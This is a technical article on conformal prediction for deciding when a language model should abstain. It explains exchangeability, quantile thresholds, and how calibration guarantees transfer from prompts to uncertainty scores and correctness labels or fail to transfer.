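# Exchangeability and Finite-Sample Guarantees for Uncertainty Scores on Language Model Outputs

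## How a threshold on an uncertainty score gets a guarantee

Large language models answer most questions fluently, including many that they get wrong. A system built on such a model can limit the harm by scoring the model's uncertainty about each answer, showing the answer when the score is below a threshold, and otherwise replying that it does not know. Conformal methods, a branch of statistics that dates from the late 1990s, set this threshold using labelled examples and attach a stated probability to the outcome. Statisticians call this a finite-sample guarantee because the probability holds at any sample size. The guarantee requires no assumption about how the model works or how its scores are distributed, but it does require exchangeability, which roughly means that the labelled examples and the new question were equally likely to arrive in any order.

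### Scores, labels and the cut-off

The simplest way to choose a cut-off is to test candidates on held-out data. Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026) describe the usual method in *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs*. It fixes a target error rate, then takes the largest cut-off that keeps the error rate among answered questions within the target on the held-out examples. This doesn't guarantee that the error rate will stay within the target on new questions. When they tuned cut-offs to strict targets for Ministral 8B on BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions, the entropy-based scores they tested left the error rate on new questions well above the target.

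The *calibration set* consists of n labelled examples held out from training, each with a prompt Xᵢ and a reference answer Yᵢ. The *uncertainty score* U is a number attached to the model's answer, and a higher score means the answer is less trusted. The system gives its answer if U is at or below the *threshold* τ and abstains otherwise.

Perplexity is one common score. If the answer has N tokens (words or pieces of words) and the model assigned probability pₜ to the t-th of them, given the prompt and the tokens before it, then

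perplexity = exp( −(1/N) · (log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log p_N) ).

An answer of two tokens with probabilities 0.9 and 0.4 has a perplexity of 1/√0.36, or about 1.67. Perplexity is lowest, at 1, when every token has probability 1. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) proposed semantic entropy in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*. To calculate it, they sample several answers to the same question, group those that mean the same thing, and take the entropy of the distribution over the groups. Semantic entropy is zero when all the samples agree.

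Neither score depends on whether the answer is correct. An *evaluator*, which can be a rule, a model or a person, judges that by comparing the answer with a reference answer and assigning a *correctness label* J, which is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. Evaluators can disagree. If the reference answer is "Canberra" and the model writes "It is Canberra", a strict string comparison gives J = 0, but most people would give J = 1. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models*, combine three models, including GPT-4o and GPT-5.1, into one evaluator. *Certified Against Which Oracle?* (2026), a paper on systems that turn questions into database queries, cites earlier evidence that changing the evaluator can change which uncertainty score looks best. In any guarantee about "correct" answers, "correct" therefore means accepted by the particular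 evaluator used.

### Exchangeability

Let Z₁, …, Zₘ be random items, such as prompts with their reference answers. They are *exchangeable* if, for every permutation σ of 1, …, m, the reordered list (Z_σ(1), …, Z_σ(m)) has the same joint distribution as (Z₁, …, Zₘ). If the items have finitely many possible values, this means that reordering a list of values does not change its probability.

Independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.) items are exchangeable, because the probability of a list is then a product, which is the same in any order. Exchangeability is a weaker condition than i.i.d. because it requires each item to have the same distribution individually but allows the items to depend on one another. The two examples that follow show dependence in opposite directions.

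In the first, a benchmark holds two hard questions and two easy ones, and a tester draws two at random without replacement. The probability of hard then easy is 2/4 × 2/3 = 1/3, and the probability of easy then hard is also 1/3, so the draws are exchangeable. They are not independent, because after a hard question only one of the remaining three is hard. The chance of drawing two hard questions is therefore 1/6, whereas independent draws would give 1/4. The same reasoning applies when someone shuffles a fixed benchmark and uses part of it for calibration and the rest for testing. The shuffle alone makes the questions exchangeable, however the benchmark was put together, but the "new question" then comes from the same benchmark, not from a user.

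In the second, a single hidden coin toss sets the difficulty of a whole sequence of questions. If the coin lands heads, all the questions come from an easy source, on which the model errs 10 percent of the time, and if it lands tails, they all come from a hard source, on which the model errs 50 percent of the time. Given the coin, the questions are independent. To an observer who cannot see the coin, each question has a 30 percent chance of error, but the chance of two errors in a row is (0.01 + 0.25)/2 = 0.13. This is higher than the 0.09 that independence would give, because a first error makes the hard source more likely. The order of the outcomes still does not affect their probability. An error followed by a success has probability (0.09 + 0.25)/2 = 0.17, and so does a success followed by an error. The same toss must apply to both the calibration questions and the new question. A fresh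 toss between calibration and deployment would be a distribution shift and would break exchangeability.

*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) gives the general background to both cases. Any mixture of exchangeable distributions is exchangeable, and the coin example is a mixture of two i.i.d. sequences. Conversely, Bruno de Finetti proved that every infinite exchangeable sequence is a mixture of i.i.d. sequences. A finite exchangeable sequence may not be such a mixture. In the four-question benchmark, drawing without replacement makes a hard question less likely after a hard one, which cannot happen in a mixture of i.i.d. sequences.

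### The rank argument

Suppose that n calibration scores U₁, …, Uₙ and the score Uₙ₊₁ of a new question are exchangeable and that no two of them are equal. A score's rank is its position when all n + 1 scores are sorted from lowest to highest. The new score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to n + 1.

The proof takes three steps:

1. Fix a rank r. Exactly one of the n + 1 scores has it, so the probabilities that U₁ has rank r, that U₂ has rank r, and so on up to Uₙ₊₁, add up to 1.
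2. Swapping the new score with any calibration score leaves the joint distribution unchanged, by exchangeability. The n + 1 probabilities are therefore all equal.
3. Each of them is 1/(n + 1).

You can check this for n = 2 by counting. Three distinct scores have six possible orderings, all equally likely, and the new score is lowest in two, in the middle in two and highest in two.

The argument makes no assumption about the shape of the score distribution or the quality of the model, but it does require the scores to be exchangeable. *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026) treats exchangeability as equivalent to the calibration and deployment data being identically distributed, for a fixed model and way of sampling answers, but identical distribution is a weaker condition. Suppose that questions arrive in a repeating order of easy,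 medium and hard, with scores 1, 2 and 3. Calibration uses one question from a random point in this rotation, and the new question is the one that follows it. Each score on its own is equally likely to be 1, 2 or 3, so the two are identically distributed. Yet the new score is higher whenever the rotation moves from easy to medium or from medium to hard, which happens two times out of three. If the scores were exchangeable, it would be higher only half the time.

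### From ranks to a threshold

The new score's rank is its position among all n + 1 scores, but the threshold must be set before the new question arrives, so it can depend only on the n calibration scores. We can use the k-th smallest calibration score as the threshold because the new score is at or below it exactly when fewer than k calibration scores are below the new score, which means the new score's rank is at most k. For example, if the calibration scores are 1.2, 1.5 and 2.1 and the new score is 1.4, one calibration score is below the new score. The new score therefore has rank 2, and it is below the second-smallest calibration score, 1.5.

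So if τ is the k-th smallest calibration score, the new score falls at or below it with probability k/(n + 1). To answer with probability at least 1 − α, where α is the rate of abstention that one is prepared to accept, take the smallest k for which k/(n + 1) reaches 1 − α. That gives the conformal quantile rule:

τ = the ⌈(1 − α)(n + 1)⌉-th smallest of U₁, …, Uₙ,

where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up to a whole number. Rounding up adds less than 1 to k, hence less than 1/(n + 1) to the probability, and so

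1 − α ≤ P(Uₙ₊₁ ≤ τ) < 1 − α + 1/(n + 1).

Xu and colleagues state this result for language models and call the event on which the system answers *participation*. (Their formula as printed lacks the brackets around n + 1.)

With n = 99 calibration scores and α = 0.1, (1 − α)(n + 1) = 90, so τ is the 90th smallest calibration score. The new score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100, and the system answers if the rank is 90 or lower. Participation is therefore exactly 0.90, which is within the general bounds of 0.90 and 0.91.

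The "+ 1" in the rule accounts for the new score itself. Someone who simply takes the 90 percent quantile of the calibration scores uses ⌈(1 − α)n⌉ instead, and sometimes falls short:

| Calibration size n | k by the conformal rule | Participation | Participation with ⌈0.9n⌉ instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 9 (exceeds n) | 1.000 | 0.889 |
| 9 | 9 | 0.900 | 0.900 |
| 10 | 10 | 0.909 | 0.818 |
| 99 | 90 | 0.900 | 0.900 |
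| 100 | 91 | 0.901 | 0.891 |
| 1,000 | 901 | 0.900 | 0.899 |

The calibration set in the first row has only eight scores, so there is no ninth-smallest score and the rule sets τ to infinity. The system then answers every question, which satisfies the guarantee but is not useful. A finite threshold requires n ≥ (1 − α)/α, or nine examples for α = 0.1 and 99 for α = 0.01. *Conformal Prediction for Natural Language Processing* (Campos, Farinhas et al., 2024) reports that about 1,000 examples is a reasonable size for most purposes. The lower bound also holds at n = 9, but it applies to the average over possible calibration sets and new questions. With a small set, participation under one particular threshold can be some way from that average.

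The same rule can be expressed as a conformal p-value for each question. The p-value is one plus the number of calibration scores at least as high as the new score, all divided by n + 1, and the system answers if it exceeds α. With n = 99 and α = 0.1, the system answers if ten calibration scores equal or exceed the new score, because the p-value is 11/100. If only nine do, the p-value is 10/100 and the system does not answer. This version needs the calibration scores for every new question, but the p-values can be computed before α is chosen.

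### What ties change

Perplexity rarely gives two questions the same score, but semantic entropy often does, because it is exactly zero whenever all the sampled answers to a question agree. Phillips and colleagues plotted the semantic entropy scores of Qwen3 4B on TriviaQA and found a substantial share of them at or near zero.

Ties don't affect the lower bound. If several scores equal τ, the system answers on all of them, which can only raise participation. But the upper bound can fail. Suppose that scores are never negative and each is zero with probability 0.95. Then any threshold the rule can choose lets through at least 95 percent of questions, even though the target at α = 0.1 is 90 percent. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove a version of the upper bound that allows for ties by adding the probability that the new score equals some calibration score. Campos and colleagues state both bounds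 for exchangeable data in general, but only the lower one holds that generally; *E-Values Expand the Scope of Conformal Prediction* (2025) includes the condition that ties have probability zero. A system that needs participation close to 1 − α can break ties with a random number attached to each score.

### Origin of the method

Angelopoulos and colleagues trace the first forms of conformal prediction to papers by Alexander Gammerman, Vladimir Vovk and Vladimir Vapnik in 1998 and by Vovk, Gammerman and Craig Saunders in 1999. Harris Papadopoulos and colleagues introduced the split version, used above, in 2002. It fits the model and the score on one part of the data and sets the threshold on another, so the model needs fitting only once. The book *Algorithmic Learning in a Random World* (2005), by Vovk, Gammerman and Glenn Shafer, set out the general theory. Jing Lei and colleagues added the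 upper bound for scores without ties in 2018.

Standard conformal prediction scores a prompt together with a *candidate answer* and returns every candidate whose score is at or below the threshold. The calibration scores come from reference answers, and the guarantee is that the returned set contains the right answer with probability at least 1 − α. This works well when there are few possible answers, as in a multiple-choice question. In open-ended text, the right answer can be worded in countless ways, and Xu and colleagues regard scoring them all as intractable, so they use the uncertainty of the model's own answer instead. The rank argument still holds, but the threshold no longer depends on the reference answers, so it is no longer tied to whether an answer is correct.

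### A valid guarantee from a worthless score

The participation guarantee depends only on the ranks of the scores, so it holds for any score, even a random number drawn separately for each question. Suppose a model answers 600 of 1,000 questions correctly and the threshold withholds 100 answers, giving the guaranteed 90 percent participation. A score good enough to withhold only wrong answers leaves 600 correct out of 900, or 67 percent. Random scores leave about 540 correct, or 60 percent, the same as with no abstention. A score that ranks answers backwards and withholds 100 correct ones leaves 500 correct, or 56 percent.

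Real scores can be almost as uninformative as random ones. A standard measure is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer has a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen correct one (counting ties as half). An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance. For the small model Gemma-3-4B-Instruct, Xu and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.71 for perplexity on simple factual questions and 0.53 on the school mathematics problems of GSM8K. A threshold on perplexity for the mathematics problems would have the same guarantee as one for the factual questions, but it would filter out hardly any errors. Semantic entropy does poorly on answers that Phillips and colleagues call "confidently wrong", where the samples repeat the same mistake and the score is close to zero. No threshold can remove these answers without also removing the correct ones that have the same score.

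A guarantee about correct answers must use the correctness labels J₁, …, Jₙ, which we have not used so far. One way is to apply the quantile rule only to the scores of calibration questions that the model got right, as *LLMs Uncertainty Quantification via Adaptive Conformal Semantic Entropy* (2026) does. This requires the score-label pairs to be exchangeable.

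## From exchangeable prompts to exchangeable scores and correctness labels

Exchangeability is easiest to justify for the questions, for instance by shuffling a benchmark. But the threshold depends on uncertainty scores and correctness labels, which exist only after the model has answered the questions and the evaluator has judged the answers. Exchangeability carries over to the scores and labels if every question goes through the same process.

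### The transfer lemma

Xu and colleagues state this result for language models. Let (X₁, Y₁), …, (Xₙ₊₁, Yₙ₊₁) be exchangeable pairs of prompt and reference answer, where the last pair belongs to the new question. Let f be the model, r the scoring function and ξ the evaluator. All three are fixed and deterministic, which means that the same input always gives the same output. Define

Uᵢ = r(f(Xᵢ) | Xᵢ) and Jᵢ = ξ(Xᵢ, Yᵢ, f(Xᵢ)).

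Then the uncertainty-correctness pairs (U₁, J₁), …, (Uₙ₊₁, Jₙ₊₁) are exchangeable.

For the proof, let Zᵢ = (Xᵢ, Yᵢ), and let h be the composition of all the steps applied to one question, so that h(Zᵢ) = (Uᵢ, Jᵢ). Let σ be any permutation of 1, …, n + 1.

1. By assumption, the reordered list (Z_σ(1), …, Z_σ(n+1)) has the same joint distribution as (Z₁, …, Zₙ₊₁).
2. If two random lists have the same distribution, they still do after we apply h to every item in both.
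3. The results are the reordered list of uncertainty-correctness pairs and the original list of them, so these two have the same distribution.

The new question's reference answer can remain unknown, because exchangeability is a property of the joint distribution and can hold for quantities that no one observes, such as Jₙ₊₁ in deployment. The score Uᵢ doesn't depend on the reference answer, so exchangeable prompts are enough for the participation guarantee. A guarantee about correctness needs the pairs of prompts and reference answers to be exchangeable.

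The function h can contain many steps. In Xu and colleagues' evaluator, Qwen2.5-7B rewrites the answer and the reference answer as full statements. A hallucination detector, HHEM-2.1-Open, then measures how similar the two statements are, and the answer is labeled correct if the similarity is above 0.8. GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 re-examine the answers that fail, and an answer is relabeled correct if both models judge it correct. Every step handles one question at a time, so the whole chain is still one function of a prompt and its reference answer.

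### Three questions in six orders

Suppose that a benchmark has three questions, A, B and C. The model's answers to A and C are correct and have scores of 1.1 and 1.4. Its answer to B is wrong and has a score of 1.9. Someone shuffles the questions, uses the first two for calibration and treats the third as new. Each of the six possible orders has probability 1/6:

| Order of questions | Scores U₁, U₂, U₃ | Labels J₁, J₂, J₃ |
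|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 1.1, 1.9, 1.4 | 1, 0, 1 |
| A, C, B | 1.1, 1.4, 1.9 | 1, 1, 0 |
| B, A, C | 1.9, 1.1, 1.4 | 0, 1, 1 |
| B, C, A | 1.9, 1.4, 1.1 | 0, 1, 1 |
| C, A, B | 1.4, 1.1, 1.9 | 1, 1, 0 |
| C, B, A | 1.4, 1.9, 1.1 | 1, 0, 1 |

Each order of the questions gives a different list of scores and labels, so each of these lists also has probability 1/6. Swapping two positions in every row gives the same six rows in a different sequence, which is what exchangeability requires. The labels alone form only three different lists. Each appears in two rows and so has probability 1/3, which makes the labels exchangeable too.

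The table also covers the case where the threshold depends only on the correct calibration answers. The new answer is correct in the four rows where A or C comes last. In two of these rows, the new score is 1.4 and the one correct calibration score is 1.1. In the other two, these scores are reversed. So if the new answer is correct, its score is equally likely to be the lower or the higher of the two correct scores. This works in general because swapping two correct answers leaves the list of labels unchanged, so the rank argument applies within the correct answers.

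A threshold based on correct answers can have a guarantee, but only for new answers that are correct. If a new answer may be wrong, its score need not be exchangeable with the correct calibration scores. If it were exchangeable, it would be at or below the highest of them at least half the time, but this happens in only two of the six rows. *Uncertainty-Aware Transformers* (Vellore and Jha, 2026), which deals with text classification, never filters its calibration set by correctness, because its guarantee is meant to cover every new example and filtering would invalidate it.

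It matters that the lemma covers the pairs, because the scores and the labels can each be exchangeable when the pairs are not. Suppose every score is 1 or 2 with equal probability, independently of the others. A calibration answer is correct if its score is 1, but the new answer is correct if its score is 2. The scores are exchangeable, and so are the labels, since each label is an independent fair coin toss, but the pairs are not. All the correct calibration answers have a score of 1, so any finite threshold based on them is 1, and the system would withhold the new answer whenever it was correct.

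### The general theorem

Xu and colleagues derive their lemma from a more general theorem about maps that turn one list into another. Let G be a map from lists of n items to lists of m items. Suppose that for every permutation π₁ of the outputs there is a permutation π₂ of the inputs such that

π₁G(w) = G(π₂w) for every list w.

Suppose that for every reordering π₁ of the outputs of G, there is a reordering π₂ of the inputs such that π₁G(w) = G(π₂w) for every list w. Then G preserves exchangeability. If W is an exchangeable list, π₂W has the same distribution as W, so π₁G(W) = G(π₂W) has the same distribution as G(W).

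Angela Dean and Joseph Verducci showed in *Linear transformations that preserve majorization, Schur concavity, and exchangeability* (1990) that a linear map preserves exchangeability if and only if it meets this condition. A language model is not a linear map, but the one-line proof doesn't use linearity, and Kuchibhotla states the theorem for arbitrary maps in *Exchangeability, Conformal Prediction, and Rank Tests* (2020).

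A map that treats each item separately meets the condition because we can take π₂ to be the same permutation as π₁. For example, moving the third question to the front moves the third uncertainty-correctness pair to the front and leaves the other pairs in the same order. The transfer lemma follows from this choice of π₂.

Some maps meet the condition even though each output depends on the whole list. For example, a developer might subtract the list's mean score from every score. The scores 1, 2 and 6 have a mean of 3, so they become −2, −1 and 3. If the scores arrive in the order 6, 1, 2, the mean is still 3 and the results are 3, −2 and −1, the same values in the new order. The condition holds whenever each output depends on its own item and on the other items, regardless of their order, as *Introduction to Infinite Dimensional Statistics and Applications* (2023) states in a lemma.

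The mean has to include the new score. Kuchibhotla shows that subtracting the mean of all the scores except the last does not preserve exchangeability in general. With one calibration score and one new score, the first result would always be zero and the second would not. (The rank argument still works in this particular case, because subtracting one number from every score leaves their order unchanged. Exchangeability is sufficient for uniform ranks, but it isn't necessary.)

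The theorem also covers scores that a developer has fitted on other data. If the training, calibration and new questions are all exchangeable, we can reorder the calibration and new questions while leaving the training questions in place. This reordering doesn't change the fitted function, so we can treat it as a fixed map on the remaining questions. Xu and colleagues rely on this for their uncertainty score, which uses a model trained to predict correctness from the language model's internal states. They divide each dataset into reference, training, calibration and test parts in the ratio 5:3:1:1 and fit the score on only the first two.

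For non-linear maps, the condition is sufficient but not necessary. For example, one map on two scores replaces the second score with the first if both are below 1, and otherwise changes nothing. It turns (0.4, 0.7) into (0.4, 0.4) and leaves (0.4, 1.7) unchanged. This map preserves exchangeability because whether both scores are below 1 doesn't depend on their order, and the outputs are either two equal numbers or the original scores. But no single permutation of the inputs swaps the outputs for every list of scores. Swapping the outputs (0.4, 1.7) requires swapping the inputs, while swapping the outputs (0.4, 0.4) requires leaving the inputs in order, because the swapped inputs (0.7, 0.4) would give (0.7, 0.7). Kuchibhotla proves a weaker necessary condition, in which the permutation of the inputs may depend on the list.

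The same reasoning applies when only some reorderings leave the joint distribution unchanged. Suppose a benchmark has two documents with two questions about each, and someone shuffles the documents and the questions within each document. Of the 24 ways to reorder the four questions, only the 8 that keep each document's questions together are certain to leave the joint distribution unchanged. If each question goes through the same process, these 8 reorderings will also leave the joint distribution of the scores and labels unchanged, but the other 16 may change it. *Conformal Prediction for Dyadic Regression Under Complex Missingness* (2026) uses this more general form of the theorem, which replaces the permutations with any collection of transformations that leave the distribution unchanged.

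### Answers sampled at random

Xu and colleagues state their lemma for deterministic models, scores and evaluators. This excludes many real systems that sample their answers at random. It also excludes semantic entropy, a score they test that is based on sampled answers. Treating the randomness as part of the data extends the lemma to these cases.

Each question has its own random seed Sᵢ, a string of random digits that determines every random choice made in processing that question. The seeds are identically distributed and independent of one another and of the questions and reference answers. The triples (Xᵢ, Yᵢ, Sᵢ) are then exchangeable. If the items have finitely many possible values, the probability of a list of triples is the probability of the list of questions and reference answers multiplied by the probability of each seed, and reordering the triples does not change this product.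 Because the seed determines every random choice, (Uᵢ, Jᵢ) = h(Xᵢ, Yᵢ, Sᵢ) for a deterministic function h. The proof of the lemma then works with triples in place of pairs.

For example, suppose a list contains one easy and one hard question in random order. The model samples a correct answer to the easy question with probability 0.9 and to the hard one with probability 0.5. If the easy question comes first, the probability of a correct answer followed by a wrong one is 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45. If the hard question comes first, it is 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05. The average is 0.25. For a wrong answer followed by a correct one, the two probabilities are 0.05 and 0.45, so the average is again 0.25.

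Besides the wording of the answer, a seed can cover the extra samples for semantic entropy, the random choices of a language model that acts as evaluator, and the random number that breaks ties between scores. The seeds can depend on one another, as long as they are exchangeable and independent of the questions. For instance, a developer could draw them without replacement from a fixed list.

Other random choices happen only once and affect every question. A developer might toss a coin to choose between two sets of instructions for the model, or train a scoring function from a random starting point. Suppose this shared random choice, Z, is independent of the questions and reference answers. Then the question-answer pairs are still exchangeable given Z, and every question goes through the same process. By the lemma, the uncertainty-correctness pairs are exchangeable given each value of Z.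 Their overall distribution is a mixture of these exchangeable distributions, so it is exchangeable too. Kuchibhotla gives a version of this argument for i.i.d. inputs, but it works for any exchangeable inputs.

The pairs can still depend on one another through Z, just as the questions did when a single hidden coin toss set their difficulty. Because the pairs are exchangeable given Z, a guarantee that follows from exchangeability holds for each value of Z, not just on average. This argument requires Z to be independent of the questions. If a developer tries 20 seeds and keeps the one with the best results on the calibration questions, the seed depends on those questions and the argument no longer applies.

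### Why the converse fails

The uncertainty-correctness pairs can be exchangeable even if the questions are not. Suppose that all the calibration questions are about geography and the new question is about history. The questions can't be exchangeable, since a history question never appears among the first n. But suppose also that, independently for each question and whatever its subject, the model gives a correct answer with a score of 1.2 with probability 0.6, a correct answer with a score of 2.0 with probability 0.1, and a wrong answer with a score of 2.0 with probability 0.3. The pairs are then i.i.d., and so exchangeable. The map from questions to pairs discards the subject, so we can't tell from a pair such as (2.0, 0) whether the question was about geography or history.

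So a change in the questions doesn't necessarily invalidate a guarantee that depends only on the pairs. However, the pairs may be exchangeable for one model, score and evaluator but not for another. A second model might do just as well on geography but get half the history questions wrong, and its pairs would not be exchangeable. Checking the questions alone could not distinguish between the two models. If the process is the same for every question and the pairs are not exchangeable, the lemma implies that the questions and reference answers were not exchangeable.

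Statisticians sometimes make use of the fact that the converse fails. *Transformations which preserve exchangeability and application to permutation tests*, by Daniel Commenges, suggests looking for a transformation that makes non-exchangeable data approximately exchangeable. For example, if each value in a time series is b times the previous value plus independent noise, the values are generally not exchangeable. Subtracting b times the previous value from each one leaves only the noise, which is i.i.d. if its distribution stays the same over time. Unlike the map in the transfer lemma, this transformation combines neighbouring items, so it depends on their order.

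### How far apart the pairs can be

Often the calibration and deployment questions have different distributions, and we would like to know how different the scores and labels can be as a result. The *total variation distance* TV(P, Q) between two distributions P and Q is the largest difference in probability that they give to any event. If P and Q are distributions of questions with reference answers, and h(P) and h(Q) are the resulting distributions of uncertainty-correctness pairs, then

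TV(h(P), h(Q)) ≤ TV(P, Q).

This is the data-processing inequality for total variation distance. To prove it, take any event B about the pairs, such as "the score is at most 1.5". B occurs exactly when h maps the question and its reference answer into B, so it is also an event about the inputs. Its probabilities under P and Q therefore differ by at most TV(P, Q).

For example, suppose there are three types of question, with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 in calibration and 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3 in deployment. The distance is 0.3, the drop in the probability of the first type. If the first two types both lead to the pair (1.2, 1) and the third leads to (2.0, 0), these pairs have probabilities 0.8 and 0.2 in calibration and 0.7 and 0.3 in deployment, so the distance shrinks to 0.1.

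The inequality still holds when the model samples its answers. Adding an independent seed with the same distribution to both sides does not change the distance between them, and it makes the processing deterministic.

We can also apply the inequality to whole lists. Suppose the calibration question is A and the new question is B with probability 0.6, and the other way round with probability 0.4. Swapping the two positions swaps these probabilities, so the distance between the distributions of the original and swapped lists is 0.2. The distance for the uncertainty-correctness pairs is therefore at most 0.2. It is 0.2 if A and B give different pairs and zero if they give the same pair. If the questions are exchangeable, the distance between the distributions of the original list and any reordering is zero, so it is also zero for the pairs, which is the transfer lemma again.

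The lemma and the inequality both require the same map at calibration and deployment. If a developer replaces the model in between, the distance between the two distributions of score-label pairs can be as large as 1, even if the questions have identical distributions.

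## When the transfer fails although the prompts are exchangeable

The transfer lemma requires a single fixed process that handles each question separately, which shuffling the questions does not ensure. The requirement can fail when a company updates its model after calibration, a server processes several users' questions together, or a developer tunes the score on the same examples that set the threshold. In each case, the questions can still be exchangeable, but the uncertainty-correctness pairs may not be.

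### A process that changes after calibration

The function h in the lemma includes not only the model and the evaluator but also the system prompt (the standing instructions the model receives before each question), the index of documents the system searches, and the sampling settings. If any of these changes after calibration, the new question goes through a different function from the calibration questions.

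Suppose 99 calibration scores are uniformly distributed between 1 and 2, and α = 0.1. The threshold τ is the 90th smallest score, which is 1.9 on average. The developer then changes the system prompt to ask for a chattier style, which adds 0.3 to the perplexity of every answer but doesn't change which answers are correct. New scores are now uniform between 1.3 and 2.3, so a new score is at or below τ with probability τ − 1.3. Participation is therefore about 0.60, although the questions are the same.

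Some changes affect only a few questions. If a new document index changes the pair for 5 percent of questions, no probability about the pair can shift by more than 0.05, so a guarantee of 0.90 participation becomes one of at least 0.85. A change of evaluator doesn't affect participation, because the scores don't depend on the labels, but it can invalidate any guarantee about correct answers.

A company may also send each question at random to one of two versions of its model. If the probability of choosing each version is the same in calibration and deployment, the choice is part of the question's random seed and the pairs stay exchangeable. They can stop being exchangeable if all the calibration questions go to the old version and the new question goes to the new version.

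A developer can also break the symmetry by filtering the calibration set with a test that new questions do not have to pass. *ConU* (Wang, Duan and colleagues, 2024), an earlier method that returns a set of sampled answers, requires every calibration question to have at least one correct answer among its samples and assumes that the new question does too. If only 80 percent of new questions do, a 90 percent guarantee that the set contains a correct answer applies only to those questions. Across all new questions, the guarantee falls to 0.8 × 0.9, or 72 percent.

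### Memory and shared servers

Some assistants keep notes from earlier conversations and use them in later ones, so the answer to the tenth question may depend on the first nine, while the answer to the first depends on no others. In an extreme case, irrelevant notes might accumulate and make each answer less certain than all the previous ones. The new score would then be higher than every calibration score, and the system would never answer when the threshold is finite. The general theorem allows each output to depend on the other questions only if their order doesn't matter. Here it does matter, because the memory contains only notes from earlier questions. A developer can avoid the problem by clearing the memory before each question, or by freezing it before calibration and using the same copy throughout, so that it is part of the fixed process.

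Questions can also affect one another on the server. The same question can get different answers even when the model's temperature is set to zero, so that it always picks the most probable next token. Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, attributes this mainly to changes in server load at nearly all language model services (quoted in Willison, 2025). Servers process several users' requests together in a batch, and a busier server may use larger batches.

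LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how batch size can change an answer. Batch size affects how the hardware splits long sums into blocks, and because computers round their results, the order of addition can change the total. A computer that kept three significant digits would calculate 1,000 + 4 as 1,000, and adding another 4 would again give 1,000. If it added the two fours first, it would get 1,008 and round this to 1,010. Real rounding errors are far smaller, but when two tokens are almost equally probable, they can determine which one the model picks, and every later token depends on that choice.

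Exchangeability can still hold if the load varies at random, independently and in the same way for every question, because the load can then be treated as part of the seed. But if a developer runs all the calibration questions at once, in full batches, and then deploys the system under live traffic, the calibration and new questions go through slightly different processes. As with the document index, the guarantee drops by at most the fraction of questions for which this difference changes the decision to answer. If that is one question in 200, a guarantee of 0.90 participation becomes one of at least 0.895. The developer can estimate this fraction by running the same questions under both conditions. Thinking Machines also offers versions of the relevant operations that give the same result at any batch size, which removes the cause. LMSYS built on these for SGLang, its software for running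 language models.

### Scores fitted or chosen on the calibration set

Suppose a developer trains a scoring model on the calibration set, and the model memorizes the labels. It gives a score of 0 to every calibration answer marked correct, 1 to every one marked wrong, and something in between to any answer it hasn't seen. The developer wants to retain 90 percent of correct answers, so they set the threshold τ to a quantile of the scores of the correct calibration answers. Those scores are all 0, so τ is 0 and the system withholds every new answer.

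Milder overfitting has the same cause. The scoring model was trained on the labels of the calibration questions but not on the label of the new one. If the new question swapped places with a calibration question, training would produce a different scoring model and the scores of the other questions could change, so the condition in the general theorem fails.

The usual remedy is to fit the score on separate data, so that it is the same fixed function for the calibration questions and the new question. With 1,000 questions, the 5:3:1:1 split that Xu and colleagues use would give 500 reference questions, 300 training questions, 100 calibration questions and 100 test questions. They use the reference questions to learn what the language model's internal states typically look like when its answers are correct and when they are wrong. On the training questions, they fit a model that combines this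 information with the language model's own confidence. The split leaves only a tenth of the labelled data for setting the threshold.

Full conformal prediction avoids the split by fitting the scoring model on all n + 1 questions, including the new one, so that it treats them all the same way. But the new question's label is unknown, so the developer would have to fit the model once for each possible label, and repeat this for every new question.

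Fitting the score on a separate split protects the guarantee but doesn't ensure that the score is useful. When Xu and colleagues applied the same kind of fitting to plain perplexity, its AUROC for Gemma-3-4B-Instruct on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, fell from 0.60 to 0.50, which is chance level. They suspect that overfitting caused the drop.

Choosing among ready-made scores can cause the same problem as fitting one. Suppose there are nine correct calibration answers and the retention target is 90 percent, so each score's threshold is the highest of its nine values. A developer compares two worthless scores, each a random number between 0 and 1 drawn separately for each question. The developer keeps the one with the lower threshold, expecting it to withhold more wrong answers.

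1. A new correct answer has a score at or below τ with probability τ, so retention is the average value of τ.
2. For a single score, τ is the highest of nine random numbers, which is 0.9 on average. Retention meets the target.
3. For the lower of the two thresholds, P(τ > t) = (1 − t⁹)². Integrating this from 0 to 1 gives an average of 1 − 2/10 + 1/19, or about 0.853.

With ten worthless scores to choose from, retention would fall to about 0.73. The choice favours whichever score happened to have low values on the calibration answers, and this luck doesn't carry over to the new answer. The developer should therefore choose the score on one set of questions and set the threshold on another.

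Wang, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *COIN*, present a method that works with many uncertainty scores, and they suggest choosing one according to whether the developer can access the model's internal information. This choice doesn't affect the guarantee because it doesn't depend on the calibration data. But trying every score and keeping the one that accepts the most calibration answers would require fresh data or a correction.

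### What counts as one example

Exchangeable prompts give one exchangeable pair per prompt, but they don't make the parts of a response exchangeable. If the tokens in an answer were exchangeable, a model would be as likely to write "Austen Jane" as "Jane Austen". Each token depends on the ones before it, so methods for individual tokens need other assumptions.

The same problem arises when a developer splits responses into factual claims and scores each claim. Suppose that 50 calibration responses contain 20 claims each, which gives 1,000 scores. Suppose also, for simplicity, that all the claims in a response have the same score and no two responses share a score. The first two calibration claims are from the same response, so their scores are always equal. If the second claim swapped places with a claim from a new response, the first two scores would differ, so the 1,000 calibration claims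 and the new claim are not exchangeable.

A developer who overlooks this and applies the conformal rule with n = 1,000 and α = 0.01 will set τ at the 991st smallest claim score. The 20 highest claim scores all come from one response, so τ is the highest of the 50 response scores. The score of a new response is at or below τ with probability 50/51, or 0.980, which is less than the target of 0.99. With α = 0.05, τ is the 951st smallest claim score, which belongs to the response with the 48th smallest score, so the probability is 48/51, or 0.941. With α = 0.1, the probability is 46/51, or 0.902, which meets the target only because of rounding.

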